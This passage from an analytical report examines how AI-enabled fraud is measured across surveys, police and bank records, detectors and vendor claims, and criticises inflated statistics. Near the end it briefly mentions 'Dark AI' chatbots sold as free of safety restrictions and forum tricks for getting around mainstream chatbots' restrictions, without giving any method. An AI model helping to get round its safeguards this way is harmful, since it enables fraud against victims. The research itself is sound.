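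There is good evidence that people wrongly say yes. To find people to interview, Cantor and colleagues put the federal survey's screening questions to 11,014 members of a commercial web panel, and 36.1% said yes to at least one, compared with 1.6% in the 2017 survey. When the researchers interviewed some of those who had said yes on this and two similar questionnaires, they found that many had reported telemarketing, spam and other annoyances. The panel was not a random sample, so the gap doesn't measure the error rate, but it suggests that people answer less carefully when no interviewer is there.

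The 2017 survey may instead have undercounted victims. Langton, Krebs and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Quality of the National Crime Victimization Survey Supplemental Fraud Survey*, report that BJS had expected about 12% of respondents to be victims, ten times the share it found. They compared the result with 14 other sources, whose rates ran from under 0.1% to 21%. The other sources may have included many false positives, or the federal questions may have been so specific that real victims didn't recognize their own experience in them. Langton and colleagues could not determine which explanation was right.

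If 1% of non-victims in Gallup's survey wrongly said yes, and every victim answered correctly, the true rate would be about 4.8% instead of 5.8%. Gallup partly guarded against this by asking how much people had lost and excluding those who had lost nothing. That should remove most of the spam and telemarketing, but not ordinary disputes with a seller or scams from 2024.

Victims may also be more willing than other people to answer a survey about scams. Florêncio and Herley (2011) show in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* that when a crime is rare, this inflates the estimated rate almost in proportion. If victims are twice as likely to respond, the estimate will be about twice the true rate. Gallup's weighting probably can't correct this, because it adjusts for characteristics such as age and education, and Gallup notes that demographics are a poor predictor of who was scammed.

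The rise from 1.25% in 2017 to 5.8% in 2025 also isn't reliable evidence that fraud grew, because the two surveys used different methods. Gallup included people who got their money back, while the 2017 figure left them out. Two-thirds of the victims in Gallup's survey recovered nothing, and counting only those would reduce 5.8% to about 3.8%. This is still three times the 2017 figure, but Gallup asked one general question, mostly online, while federal interviewers asked about seven specific frauds.

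### How $68 billion was computed

Losses are harder to estimate than the number of victims, because a few victims account for most of the money lost. Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley give the example of a survey of 1,000 people in a population of 200 million. Each respondent represents 200,000 people, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national total. If the claim is false or includes an extra zero typed by mistake, an opposite error is unlikely to cancel it out, because nobody can report a loss below zero.

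The FTC's 2006 survey of identity theft reached 4,917 people, and analysts discarded the answers of two of them. One had claimed a loss of $999,999 from "theft of intellectual property". Including the two would have added $37.3 billion to the estimated losses of $15.6 billion. The FTC's estimates for 2004 and 2008 were $47 billion and $54 billion, so either losses fell by two-thirds and then recovered, or the estimates were very noisy.

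Florêncio and Herley suggest checking the ratio of the mean loss to the median. A high ratio means that a few large losses dominate. The ratio for American household wealth is about 4, which they argue is high enough that researchers should sample the richest households separately. Above 4, an ordinary survey would need an impractically large sample. The ratio for losses was 5.5 in the 2017 federal survey and is 11 in Gallup's.

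Gallup reached its total by multiplying the share of adults who were personally scammed, the adult population and the mean loss:

5.8% × 267,241,508 × $4,371 ≈ $68 billion

The mean here is lower than $5,578 because it excludes scams against other household members. Without weighting, 5.8% of the sample is about 300 people, whose losses total about $1.3 million. Gallup multiplied that sum by roughly 52,000, the number of adults each respondent represents. A single respondent who had lost $500,000 would have added about $26 billion to the estimated total.

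A survey can also miss the largest losses. Suppose one adult in 20,000 lost $500,000 to a scam in 2025. That would be about 13,400 people and $6.7 billion. Roughly three out of four surveys of Gallup's size would include none of these victims and so miss the whole $6.7 billion. If a survey did include one, its estimate of these losses would be $26 billion.

Gallup gives a 95% confidence interval of $33 billion to $114 billion. Gallup calculated it with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing respondents and measures how much the mean varies. This shows how sensitive the estimate is to the large losses in the sample, but it can't correct false answers or add victims the survey missed. Gallup also asked about only one scam per household and left out children, so its total would be somewhat low even if every answer were accurate.

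Gallup's survey seems to deserve some trust because it discloses its median, its interval and its calculation, although Florêncio and Herley concluded that the cybercrime surveys of their time deserved none. Even the bottom of Gallup's interval is twice the amount reported to the FTC, so Americans probably lose much more than they report. But the estimate is too imprecise for measuring change. If Gallup repeated its survey next year and got $100 billion, that would still fall within this year's interval. The federal survey's estimate of $3.2 billion for 2017 isn't a usable baseline, since BJS also capped the largest losses to protect respondents' privacy.

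An estimate of AI-related losses would be weaker still. Multiplying $68 billion by 12% gives about $8 billion, but this assumes that the average loss was the same whether or not the victim suspected AI. If 12% of the roughly 300 personal victims suspected AI, the estimate would rest on about 36 people, and one or two large losses among them could determine the result.

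## Police and bank records, and why the sources disagree

Neither police nor banks designed their records to show which tools an offender used, and both can handle a fraud case without anyone looking for AI. They still seem better placed than victims to know what a scammer did, since police can seize devices and banks can see where the money went.

### How a fraud becomes a police record

In England and Wales, the City of London Police records fraud for all forces. Victims report to its national service, Report Fraud, which replaced Action Fraud on 4 December 2025. Some victims go to their local force instead. Under the Home Office (2023) counting rules, that force must pass the crime on to the national service. The force opens its own case only if it has arrested someone, has a local suspect, is called while the offender is committing the fraud or has just finished, or receives the case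 back from the national fraud bureau.

The City of London Police's crime registrar and staff then use the counting rules to decide whether a report is a crime and how to classify it. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of fraud and computer misuse statistics for England and Wales* describes these rules as complex and identifies gaps in the force's checks on its data. Most frauds fall under one legal definition, fraud by false representation, which means making a statement one knows to be untrue or misleading. The offence is the same whether the offender makes the statement in a letter or through a deepfake, so the offence code doesn't record whether AI was used.

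That information would have to come from a flag, a marker that police add to a record alongside the offence. Police forces use shared software to flag offences involving knives, domestic abuse, child sexual abuse and online crime, but ONS mentions no flag for AI. An online-crime flag can distinguish a fake trading site from a doorstep swindle, but it can't show whether the scammer used a deepfake or a stolen photograph. Records can be detailed when the tool is easy to observe. London's police report that the victim saw the knife in 53% of knife offences, was threatened with an unseen knife in 22%, and was injured with the knife in 26%. A similar record for AI would distinguish scams in which an investigator found the software from those in which the victim only suspected that AI was used.

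The national figures also combine reports from different sources. In the year to June 2026, the public made 348,944 reports directly. Cifas, an industry body whose members share information about fraud, referred 405,990 offences, 8% more than the year before. UK Finance, the trade body for banks, sent about 1 million reports, a rise of 79%, which ONS attributes mainly to closer engagement between UK Finance and its members. Police record Cifas reports as crimes if the reports meet the counting rules, but use UK Finance reports as intelligence.

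Report Fraud also changed how police record offences, so ONS warns that year-on-year differences may not reflect changes in crime. A media campaign for the new service, which ONS listed for January 2026, may have increased reports too.

### Police forces that count deepfakes

Hong Kong's police have kept separate statistics on deepfake fraud since 2023. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a reply to a legislator in June 2024, describes the three cases they had recorded by the end of May. In the largest, in January 2024, an employee received a phishing email from someone posing as the chief financial officer of the company's British head office. The employee joined a video conference and then authorised transfers of about HK$200 million (US$26 million). Police believe the fraudsters made the video beforehand from public footage. The fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further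 payment instructions by text. A similar call in May cost another company nearly HK$4 million. In the earliest case, a gang used stolen identities and face-swapping software to apply for HK$200,000 in online loans.

The legislator cited a study that reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2024. The police recorded one case that quarter and none in the same quarter of 2023.

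The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ21* counts three deepfake cases from January to November 2024: the two company frauds and a syndicate that police broke up in October. The syndicate used deepfakes in online dating to draw people across Asia into cryptocurrency investments. Police arrested 27 people, and the case involved more than HK$360 million. It counts as one case, though it presumably had many victims. In 2025, scammers used a deepfake of a victim's acquaintance to divert HK$145 million in virtual assets, the largest fraud of the year's first nine months, according to The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings*. The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026) reports that police recorded 11,565 technology crimes from January to May 2026, none of them deepfake scams.

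These small numbers show that deepfake fraud happens and that a single case can be very large. Figures from the Anti-Deception Coordination Centre's *Scam Situation in Hong Kong* imply about 44,500 deception cases in 2024, with losses of about HK$9.2 billion. The three deepfake cases are less than 0.01% of all deception cases, but the January video call alone equals about 2% of the losses.

The numbers can't show a trend. If police recorded three cases every 11 months on average, they would record none in about a quarter of all five-month periods, so the zero for early 2026 is weak evidence of a decline. The numbers also don't measure AI-involved fraud as a whole. The government's 2024 reply defines deepfakes as falsified images made with deep learning, which excludes scam messages written by a chatbot. And police can count only the deepfakes that they or a victim discover, and discovery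 is more likely when a company has lost millions and calls in investigators.

Police separately count deepfake videos that impersonate officials or celebrities. They found or received reports of 20 between November 2023 and January 2024, one in March 2024, and no more by the end of November 2024. It seems more likely that people stopped reporting such videos than that scammers stopped making them. Police had received no reports of anyone losing money as a direct result of the 21 videos.

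The same police force does not record whether blackmail cases involve AI. Hong Kong Government's *LCQ11*, a reply to a question about the 2,143 blackmail cases from January 2025 to May 2026, says that AI is not a category of crime but "merely one of the tools or means" of committing one. AI is also only a tool in fraud, yet police do count fraud cases that involve deepfakes. They can also add categories for new methods. In 2026 they began counting "payment link fraud" separately, and they had recorded 1,026 cases by May.

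Singapore's police do not count deepfake scams. In August 2024 the home affairs minister told parliament that police had received some reports but that "the number is not high" (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Number of Scams Perpetuated Through Deepfake Video and Images*, 2024). The ministry's later reply, *Reports and enforcement actions involving AI-generated deepfake content impersonating public figures* (2026), explains that identifying AI content typically takes a detailed forensic examination, which an investigation may not need and which may be inconclusive. Police can order platforms to block scam content whether or not AI generated it, so they have little operational reason to check whether it did.

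### What banks can see

UK Finance publishes annual totals of the fraud its members report. Members reported £1.28 billion stolen through payment fraud in 2025, 4% more than in 2024, according to a press release that Verafin reprinted as *Fraud Remains a National Security Threat as Criminals Steal Almost £1.3 Billion* (2026). Banks record the payments, so these totals depend less on victims' memories than survey estimates do. But they leave out money sent through companies outside UK Finance and scams that customers never told their bank about.

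The release also gives the origin of *authorised push payment* fraud, in which a scammer deceives a customer into making the transfer. About 66% of these cases start online and 17% through phone networks. Customers can usually tell the bank whether a scam began with an advertisement or a call, but they could mostly only guess, as Gallup's respondents did, whether AI had produced the advertisement.

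American banks file suspicious activity reports with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a unit of the Treasury, when they suspect a transaction involves crime. They filed more than 4.1 million in 2025, almost 8% more than in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters. In November 2024, FinCEN (2024) asked banks to mark reports about deepfakes with the key term "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD". Reports of suspected deepfakes had risen since 2023, often involving forged or altered identity documents that criminals used to get past identity checks.

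A count of this key term could include cases where AI was used in a way that victims never see. An offender might use an AI-made passport to open a bank account, then use the account to collect money from victims who dealt only with human scammers. AI would then have helped move the money, the step where it otherwise seems least useful.

FinCEN does not appear to have published such a count, although its *Dating or Defrauding* (2026) still refers banks to the alert. In September 2026 it did publish a count for another kind of fraud. Banks and other financial companies had filed 33,904 reports about suspected cryptocurrency investment scams between September 2023 and the end of 2025. The count followed a 2023 alert about these scams (Greig, 2026, *Treasury urges banks to file cyber scam reports*).

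That analysis also shows why a count of deepfake reports would be hard to interpret. Greig describes the $12.7 billion in the reports as stolen from Americans, but FinCEN calls it financial activity tied to suspected scams. Institutions typically saw only one phase of a scam, so two of them may have reported the same money as it passed through. Greig also reports that filings grew by nearly 11% a month, which would compound to roughly a seventeenfold increase over the whole period. Some of that increase probably came from banks learning to recognise and report these scams. A count of the deepfake key term would probably climb in its first years for the same reason, even if criminals used deepfakes no more than before.

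### The sources side by side

The table compares six sources for 2025. Their totals overlap, so they should not be added together.

| Source | What it counts | Who decides that AI was present | Losses | AI share | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC3 | Cybercrime complaints | Complainants, by mentioning AI | $20.9 billion | 2.2% of complaints, 4.3% of losses | AI share too low |
| Gallup | Scams that cost US households money | Respondents, when asked | $68 billion | 12% of scams | AI share too high or too low |
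| FTC | Consumers' fraud reports | No one | $15.9 billion | – | Losses too low |
| UK Finance | Payment fraud that members report | No one, for the headline total | £1.28 billion | – | Losses too low |
| Hong Kong police | Deception cases | Police, for deepfakes only | HK$8.1 billion | At least 1.8% of losses, from one case | Losses and AI share too low |
| FinCEN | Suspicious activity reports | Bank staff, by adding a key term | No total | No known count | Some amounts counted twice |

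The two American figures for AI, IC3's 2.2% and Gallup's 12%, probably differ mainly because only Gallup asked about AI. The two sources also count different events. Many people complain to IC3 about phishing or extortion without having lost money, while every scam in Gallup's figure involved a loss. But this explains little of the gap. Without phishing, the AI-related share of IC3 complaints rises only to 2.6%, and even for investment fraud it is 6.0%, half of Gallup's figure.

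The same two figures could result from very different rates of AI use. If scammers used AI in 40% of scams, and 5.5% of those victims mentioned it unprompted while 30% said yes when asked, then 2.2% of complaints would mention AI and 12% of survey respondents would report it. The figures would be the same if scammers used AI in 4% of scams and some other victims wrongly reported it. For example, half of the AI scam victims might mention AI unprompted, along with 0.2% of the others, and three-quarters might say yes when asked, along with 9.4% of the others. We therefore can't tell from the gap between the two sources which is closer to the truth.

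Neither figure is the AI-attributable share, because neither IC3 nor Gallup tried to find out what would have happened without AI. If a fifth of the AI-involved cases would not have happened without AI, as in the example of 1,000 frauds, Gallup's 12% would mean that 2.4% of all scams were attributable to AI. If AI doubled the risk of being defrauded, half of the AI-involved cases would be attributable to it, or 6% of all scams. With IC3's 2.2%, the same assumptions give 0.4% and 1.1%.

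Better detection of AI use would not show whether a fraud would have succeeded without it. Hong Kong's police believe that the fraudsters in the HK$200 million case used a deepfake, but the employee might have paid after the phishing email and an ordinary phone call.

### Opposite directions in the same year

Official sources can also show opposite trends in fraud. Victim Support's *A shocking rise in fraud incidents* reports that the Crime Survey's estimate of fraud in England and Wales rose 31% in the year to March 2025, from 3.2 million to 4.2 million incidents. In the same year, reports to Action Fraud fell 4% to 299,046, according to ONS. UK Finance's reports fell 2%, while those from Cifas rose 10%.

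The survey and the police figures could both be accurate. For every 100 incidents in the survey, Action Fraud received about 10 reports in the first year and about 7 in the second. With a drop that large in the reporting rate, the number of reports would fall even if fraud rose 31%. The rate could drop this much if most of the growth was in card misuse, which victims may report only to their bank.

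The survey and police figures don't cover exactly the same period either. Survey interviews in the year to March 2025 covered frauds as far back as April 2023, so they included some from the previous police year. Someone arguing that AI was driving up fraud could cite the survey, and a sceptic could cite Action Fraud, but neither figure contains any information about AI.

Even figures from one police force can move in opposite directions. Hong Kong's losses from technology crime rose 23.2% in 2025, to HK$6.32 billion (RTHK, 2026), while its losses from deception fell 11.3%. The two categories overlap, but technology crime also includes hacking and online blackmail, and police did not class about 15,700 of the 43,212 deception cases as internet deception. Police attributed the rise in technology-crime losses to scammers moving from credit card fraud to taking over whole accounts.

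## Finding AI in scam material, and figures published by companies

Victims, police and banks seldom know whether a scammer used AI, but spam filters keep millions of scammers' messages. Researchers can run an AI detector on each message and count how many it flags, or use how often certain words appear to estimate what share of the whole collection was written with AI.

Detectors are unreliable on single texts. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in 2023 because of its "low rate of accuracy". Many detectors are also biased against people who write non-standard varieties of a language, which is a serious flaw here because many scammers write in a second language. Liang, Izzo and colleagues developed the word-frequency method in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) partly to avoid these problems.

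### Estimating a share from word frequencies

The method needs two reference collections of the same kind of text, one written by people and one by AI. Liang and colleagues studied peer reviews of papers submitted to a conference. Their human collection was older reviews that they knew people had written. For the AI collection, they gave a language model the papers and the reviewing instructions and had it write reviews.

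They then counted how often each adjective appeared in each collection. With these frequencies, they could calculate the probability of any sentence's particular mix of adjectives if a person had written it, P(x), and if AI had, Q(x). If AI wrote a share α of the sentences in a new collection, the probability of each sentence is

(1 − α) × P(x) + α × Q(x)

The estimate is the value of α that makes the whole new collection most probable. To check the method, the researchers ran it on mixtures whose AI share they knew.

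Suppose, for example, that the word "meticulous" appears in 2% of human sentences, 20% of AI sentences and 5% of the new sentences being studied. If α is the share of new sentences written by AI, then 0.02 × (1 − α) + 0.20 × α = 0.05, so α is about 17%. Researchers can estimate this share without deciding whether a person or an AI wrote any particular sentence.

Liang and colleagues estimated that AI had written or substantially modified 10.6% of sentences in reviews for one AI conference in 2024 and 16.9% for another in 2023. They found no significant sign of AI text in reviews for the *Nature* family of journals.

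Researchers later applied the same method to consumer complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and estimated that roughly 18% of the text was AI-assisted by late 2024. Victims of fraud probably use chatbots too, so AI writing in scam messages does not show that criminals have gained something other people lack. A useful comparison for scam messages would be the AI share of ordinary marketing email over the same months.

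A simpler version of the method doesn't need a collection of AI-written text. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) extends the pre-ChatGPT trend in a word's use and compares it with actual use. By December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against an expected 33%, so AI must have added the word to at least 17% of them. The share of abstracts written with AI must be higher, because some of them would have contained "these" anyway. That share is at least 25% (0.17/0.67), which assumes AI put "these" in every abstract it helped write.

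Both versions go out of date. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) finds that words favoured by AI become more common and then less so as developers release new models. A word list made with a 2023 chatbot could suggest that AI use was falling when scammers had only switched to a newer chatbot. Scammers can also tell a chatbot to avoid the telltale words.

### The study of malicious email

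The largest measurement of AI in scam material takes the first approach, classifying individual messages. *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) ran three AI-text detectors on hundreds of thousands of emails that the security company Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. The team came from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda. To measure the detectors' errors, it used emails sent before ChatGPT's release, which people had almost certainly written, and AI emails it had generated itself.

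Using the most precise detector, they estimated that AI generated at least 51% of spam in April 2025, but only about 14% of business email compromise messages. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that the AI share of spam rose steadily until early 2024, jumped in March and has fluctuated since July of that year. The share for business email compromise grew much more slowly. A fake request from a chief executive may be only a few lines long, so AI helps the sender less and a detector has less text to analyze.

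According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), the AI emails were more formal than human ones and had fewer grammatical errors, but conveyed no more urgency. Some of the AI emails were reworded copies of one another. Barracuda takes this as a sign that senders were testing which wording got past filters and drew more clicks.

Barracuda doesn't report whether the total number of malicious emails rose, or how many recipients clicked or paid. The AI share could have reached 51% with no increase in the total if senders had used a chatbot to rewrite emails they would have sent anyway. Barracuda also suggests that the better writing helps emails evade filters, but the study can't test this because its sample consists of emails that Barracuda caught. If AI does help emails get through, its share of the malicious emails people read is higher than 51%.

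Other security companies publish higher figures. VIPRE found that AI had generated 40% of business email compromise messages, according to BetaNews' *40 percent of BEC attacks are AI generated*. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on AI phishing, repeats KnowBe4's figure of 82% for phishing emails. The companies have different customers and may count partly AI-written emails differently. Their detectors may also make more mistakes.

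### Correcting for a detector's errors

A detector's *sensitivity* is the share of AI messages that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of human messages that it correctly leaves alone. The share it flags overall, the observed share, includes some human messages, just as IC3's count of AI-related complaints can include scams without AI. Solving the same equation for the true share gives

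true share = (observed share + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, and flags 51% of messages. The true share is then (0.51 + 0.98 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.98 − 1), or 63%. The table shows how the answer changes if the specificity is really one percentage point lower or higher.

| Messages flagged | True share if specificity is 97% | If 98% | If 99% |
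|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 62.3% | 62.8% | 63.3% |
| 14% | 14.3% | 15.4% | 16.5% |
| 3% | 0% | 1.3% | 2.5% |

When the detector flags half of all messages, a one-point change in its specificity hardly changes the estimate. When it flags 3%, a specificity one point higher doubles the estimate, and one point lower reduces it to zero. At a specificity of 96%, the formula gives a negative share. When AI-written messages are rare, false positives outnumber the real cases, as in surveys of rare frauds. If AI wrote 100 of 10,000 messages, this detector would correctly flag 80 of them and wrongly flag 198 of the other 9,900.

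So researchers can't use such a detector to tell when scammers first used AI, or to measure how common AI is in a type of scam where it is rare. Emails from before ChatGPT give a good estimate of specificity, but human writing changes, and a detector that correctly classified 98% of emails from 2022 may do worse on emails from 2026.

Estimates of large shares depend more on the detector's sensitivity, which is harder to measure because researchers have to test it on AI messages they made themselves. Scammers' prompts may produce text that is harder to recognise. If the real sensitivity is 60% and the detector flags 51% of messages, the true share is 84%. If the sensitivity is 45%, the formula gives 114%, which is impossible.

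### Deloitte's $40 billion

Probably the most quoted forecast of AI fraud comes from the consultancy Deloitte, which advises banks on fraud. Deloitte predicted in 2024 that generative AI "could enable fraud losses to reach" $40 billion in the United States by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. It puts the growth rate at 32% a year, but losses growing at that rate would reach only $37 billion.

The $12.3 billion covers fraud across the 26 types that IC3 tracks, whether or not it involved AI, and is close to IC3's total of about $12.5 billion for all complaints in 2023. Deloitte's staff scored each type for its "generative AI fraud risk", then used past trends and their own judgement to assign it growth rates under conservative, base and aggressive assumptions about how far criminals would adopt AI. All three scenarios include AI, so the forecast can't show how much of the growth AI would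 cause.

Other publications soon dropped that distinction. Auto Finance News reported that "losses tied to gen AI" would rise from $12.3 billion to $40 billion, which counts all the fraud of 2023 as AI fraud. *Agentic Literacy Debt* (2026), a paper on public understanding of AI, gives Deloitte's range as $22 billion to $40 billion and calls these "GenAI-enabled losses".

Deloitte's forecast of total losses has been close so far. Its growth rate of 32% a year implied losses of about $21 billion in 2025, and IC3 reported $20.9 billion. But complaints that mentioned AI accounted for only $893 million of this, and the total doesn't show how much AI actually contributed.

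The forecast for business email compromise, which Deloitte singled out as vulnerable to AI, looks less accurate. In the aggressive scenario, losses from AI email fraud alone could total about $11.5 billion by 2027, compared with $2.7 billion for all business email compromise in 2022. If $11.5 billion is an annual figure, steady growth would have taken losses past $6 billion in 2025, but IC3 recorded about $3 billion.

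### Scams linked to AI vendors

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, has compared scams with and without links to sellers of AI tools. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* reports that linked operations took an average of $3.2 million, against $719,000 for the others, and generated 35.1 transfers a day, against 3.89. These figures compare different operations, so they do not establish The Next Web's conclusion that AI lets "the same operation" reach and convert more people.

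The vendors sell on illicit marketplaces such as Huione Guarantee, where one offered "face-changing services" for $200 in cryptocurrency, according to DL News. Chainalysis counts an operation as linked to AI if it can observe a connection between the operation and a vendor. A scammer who uses ordinary ChatGPT has no such connection and ends up in the comparison group, which DIGIT describes as scams "without visible links to AI". Including AI users in that group could hide part of a real effect.

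A larger bias probably runs the other way. Large operations have more money to spend on tools, and they make more payments that could reveal a link to a vendor. Suppose there are 1,000 scams and AI makes no difference to any of them. A hundred are large and take $5 million each, and 900 are small and take $500,000 each. If Chainalysis can link 56 of the large ones and 37 of the small ones to a vendor, the linked scams average $3.2 million and the rest $718,000, which is almost exactly the reported gap.

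AI may well have increased these scams' income. To show this, Chainalysis would need to follow the same operations before and after their first AI purchase and compare them with operations of similar size that made none.

Chainalysis's total for a given year also needs care, because it rises as the company identifies more scammers' wallets. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that Chainalysis first put scam revenue for 2024 at $9.9 billion and later raised this to $12 billion. The company's early figure for 2025 was $14 billion, which is 41% higher than the first figure for 2024 but only 17% higher than the revised one.

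### Percentage rises in deepfakes

Companies that check customers' identities for banks and other businesses often report very large increases in deepfakes. Deloitte repeats a claim that deepfake incidents in financial technology rose 700% in 2023, and a Deloitte brochure on digital fraud cites a 3,100% annual rise in attempted fraud using generative AI. Neither source gives the number of cases before the increase.

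A company that runs a million checks a year and finds 10 deepfakes in the first year and 80 in the second can truthfully report a 700% rise, although deepfakes have gone from 0.001% of checks to 0.008%. The same rise could come entirely from better software. If a new detector catches 80% of deepfakes and the old one caught 10%, the company will find eight times as many even if criminals submit the same number. The count can also jump when a company signs up clients that criminals target heavily, such as cryptocurrency exchanges. A deepfake that the company catches is usually a failed fraud, so even a real rise in attempts does not necessarily mean that losses rose.

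*Send to which account?* (2025), a study of a chatbot that baits scammers, cites a news report linking ChatGPT to a 1,265% rise in phishing emails, a figure from the security company SlashNext. IC3's phishing complaints fell by about a third between 2023 and 2025. Complaints are a poor measure of how many emails criminals send, but a nearly fourteenfold increase in emails evidently didn't produce a comparable increase in complaints.

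### The withdrawn ransomware paper

In ransomware attacks, criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment to release them. In *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) wrote that AI "drives 80%" of these attacks. The MIT Sloan School of Management hosted the working paper, and two of its four authors worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity vendor.

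The figure comes from a list of 2,811 attacks in 2023 and 2024. The paper labels eight criminal groups as AI-enabled and counts all their attacks, which total 2,272, or 80.8% of the list. It does not establish that AI was used in any particular attack. If a group had used a chatbot once to translate a ransom note, all its attacks would have counted.

There was little evidence for the labels. For four of the groups, including the two largest, LockBit and RansomHub, the paper cites advisories from the US cybersecurity agency. Gooding (2025) reports in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* that none of those advisories mentions AI. These four groups account for 1,707 attacks, and without them the share falls from 81% to 20%. For a fifth group, Akira, the source is a web page headed "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which is a prediction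 about the year after the data end.

The paper is dated April 2025. That September, Sivesind (2025) told security professionals in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had "powered" the attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". In late October the security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous", and by October 31 MIT had taken it offline. Techzine reported that MIT Sloan also gave its blog post about the paper a more neutral title.

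In a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, Beaumont argued that companies that respond to attacks mostly find that attackers got in by familiar means, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. These findings are better evidence of how the attacks began than the reputation of the group behind them, but they can't rule out that a criminal used AI to write some code or choose a target.

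### $12.5 billion in AI fraud

ScamVerify, a service for checking suspicious calls and messages, reported on its website in March 2026 that AI-enabled fraud losses "hit $12.5 billion in 2025". *1 in 4 Americans Hit by AI Deepfake Voice Scams in 2026* (Leo, 2026) presents this as a global figure and credits it to "FBI IC3 / Experian".

IC3's AI-related losses for 2025 were a fourteenth of that amount. According to the FTC, Americans reported losing $12.5 billion to all kinds of fraud in 2024, and *Agentic Literacy Debt* correctly describes the figure that way. It is also roughly the total losses reported to IC3 in 2023. Leo doesn't show how the figure was reached, so either total could be the source. In both cases, someone would have relabelled all reported American fraud as AI fraud and moved it to a later year.

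Leo also credits the forecast of $40 billion by 2027 to another firm, Juniper Research, and says losses will rise to that amount from $12.5 billion in 2025. That would require growth of 79% a year, more than twice the rate in Deloitte's forecast.

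## Evidence from offenders and from AI companies

Scammers know which tools they use, and AI companies can read what scammers type into their chatbots. Researchers have studied criminals' forum posts and interviewed people who worked in scam compounds, and AI companies have searched their own logs. These sources are better evidence of AI use than a victim's guess, but they are much weaker evidence of how much AI increases fraud, because scammers who use ChatGPT every day can't easily tell how much they would have made without it.

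### What offenders write on open forums

For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre archive of more than 100 million posts made on underground forums and chat channels over more than 15 years. They looked for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (having AI write a program from plain-language instructions). They kept the 97,895 matching threads that began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 10, 2025.

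The researchers selected 300 threads at random for close reading, another 300 from across the topics that a statistical model had found, and 2,603 that a language model had labelled as being about AI coding. Two researchers sorted these 3,203 threads by theme, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions. About 80% of the threads the language model labelled were relevant, but reading only those would have given the impression that criminals mainly use AI for coding. Other uses were far more common in the other samples.

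Most of those uses were in schemes that earn little per attempt and that offenders had already automated. Forum members used chatbots to write blogs that earn advertising revenue, to produce text for e-books and to run social media bots. Some used AI in romance scams and in "eWhoring" (simulating sexual conversations with other people for money). One member described replying in a cloned voice in real time and making deepfake video calls to the few people who demanded more proof. The researchers saw almost no first-hand discussion of deepfakes in frauds against companies, such as the Hong Kong video call. Members mostly talked about news reports of such cases.

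Some members thought AI was hurting their business. They believed lonely people were turning to chatbots for romance, and that others had grown wary of anything that looked automated. If they are right, AI prevents some romance fraud even when nobody uses it for defence, and a count of AI-involved scams would miss this.

Hughes and colleagues found little sign that AI helps beginners become cybercriminals. Most cybercrime relies on ready-made scripts, which sellers often give away once they become less effective, so writing code was seldom the obstacle. Beginners who tried to have AI write code couldn't find and fix the mistakes, and most of the people who saved time could already program. "Dark AI" chatbots such as WormGPT, which sellers advertise as free of safety restrictions, attracted many requests for free access but few reports of useful results. The apparent developers of one admitted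 that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT. After late 2024, users complained that tricks for getting around the mainstream chatbots' restrictions usually stopped working within a week.

Much of this argument rests on the absence of forum posts. The researchers reason that if AI had made cybercriminals much more productive, someone on the forums would be selling tools or guides based on it. But they acknowledge that people with an effective method have less reason to post about it. For example, threads about AI-written articles peaked early and then declined, which the researchers interpret as a possible sign that the method had begun to work and people no longer needed advice. However, those threads had started with reports of success, which the researchers never found for AI-written malware.

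They also criticize laboratory studies and reports from security vendors and AI companies. Experienced researchers in a well-funded laboratory may achieve things that ordinary criminals can't, or that would cost criminals more than using an old script. Security vendors have an incentive to present a small experiment as a major trend, and vendors and AI companies generally don't publish the data behind their reports. The criticism of laboratory studies seems stronger for hacking than for scams, because anyone with a free chatbot can produce a fluent message in Portuguese.

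### AI along the stages of a fraud

Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, counted mentions of AI on Dread, an English-language darknet forum modelled on Reddit. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine fraud communities, dated February 2018 to January 2026, and assigned each community to one of six stages of fraud. They searched for 32 AI-related terms and found them in 1,102 posts and comments, or 0.30% of the total.

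| Stage | What the communities discuss | Posts and comments | With an AI term | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking tools | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Data acquisition | Stolen cards and card skimming | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Fraud methods and refund fraud | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity | Fake and forged documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Banks' security | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
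| Extraction | Money laundering | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

The hacking community accounts for 62% of the mentions of AI, while execution and extraction together have only 8 mentions. Those two stages are small, but they would have had about 52 mentions at the overall rate, and about 24 at the average rate outside the hacking community. AI seems to be an unusually rare topic among people discussing how to get past banks and launder money.

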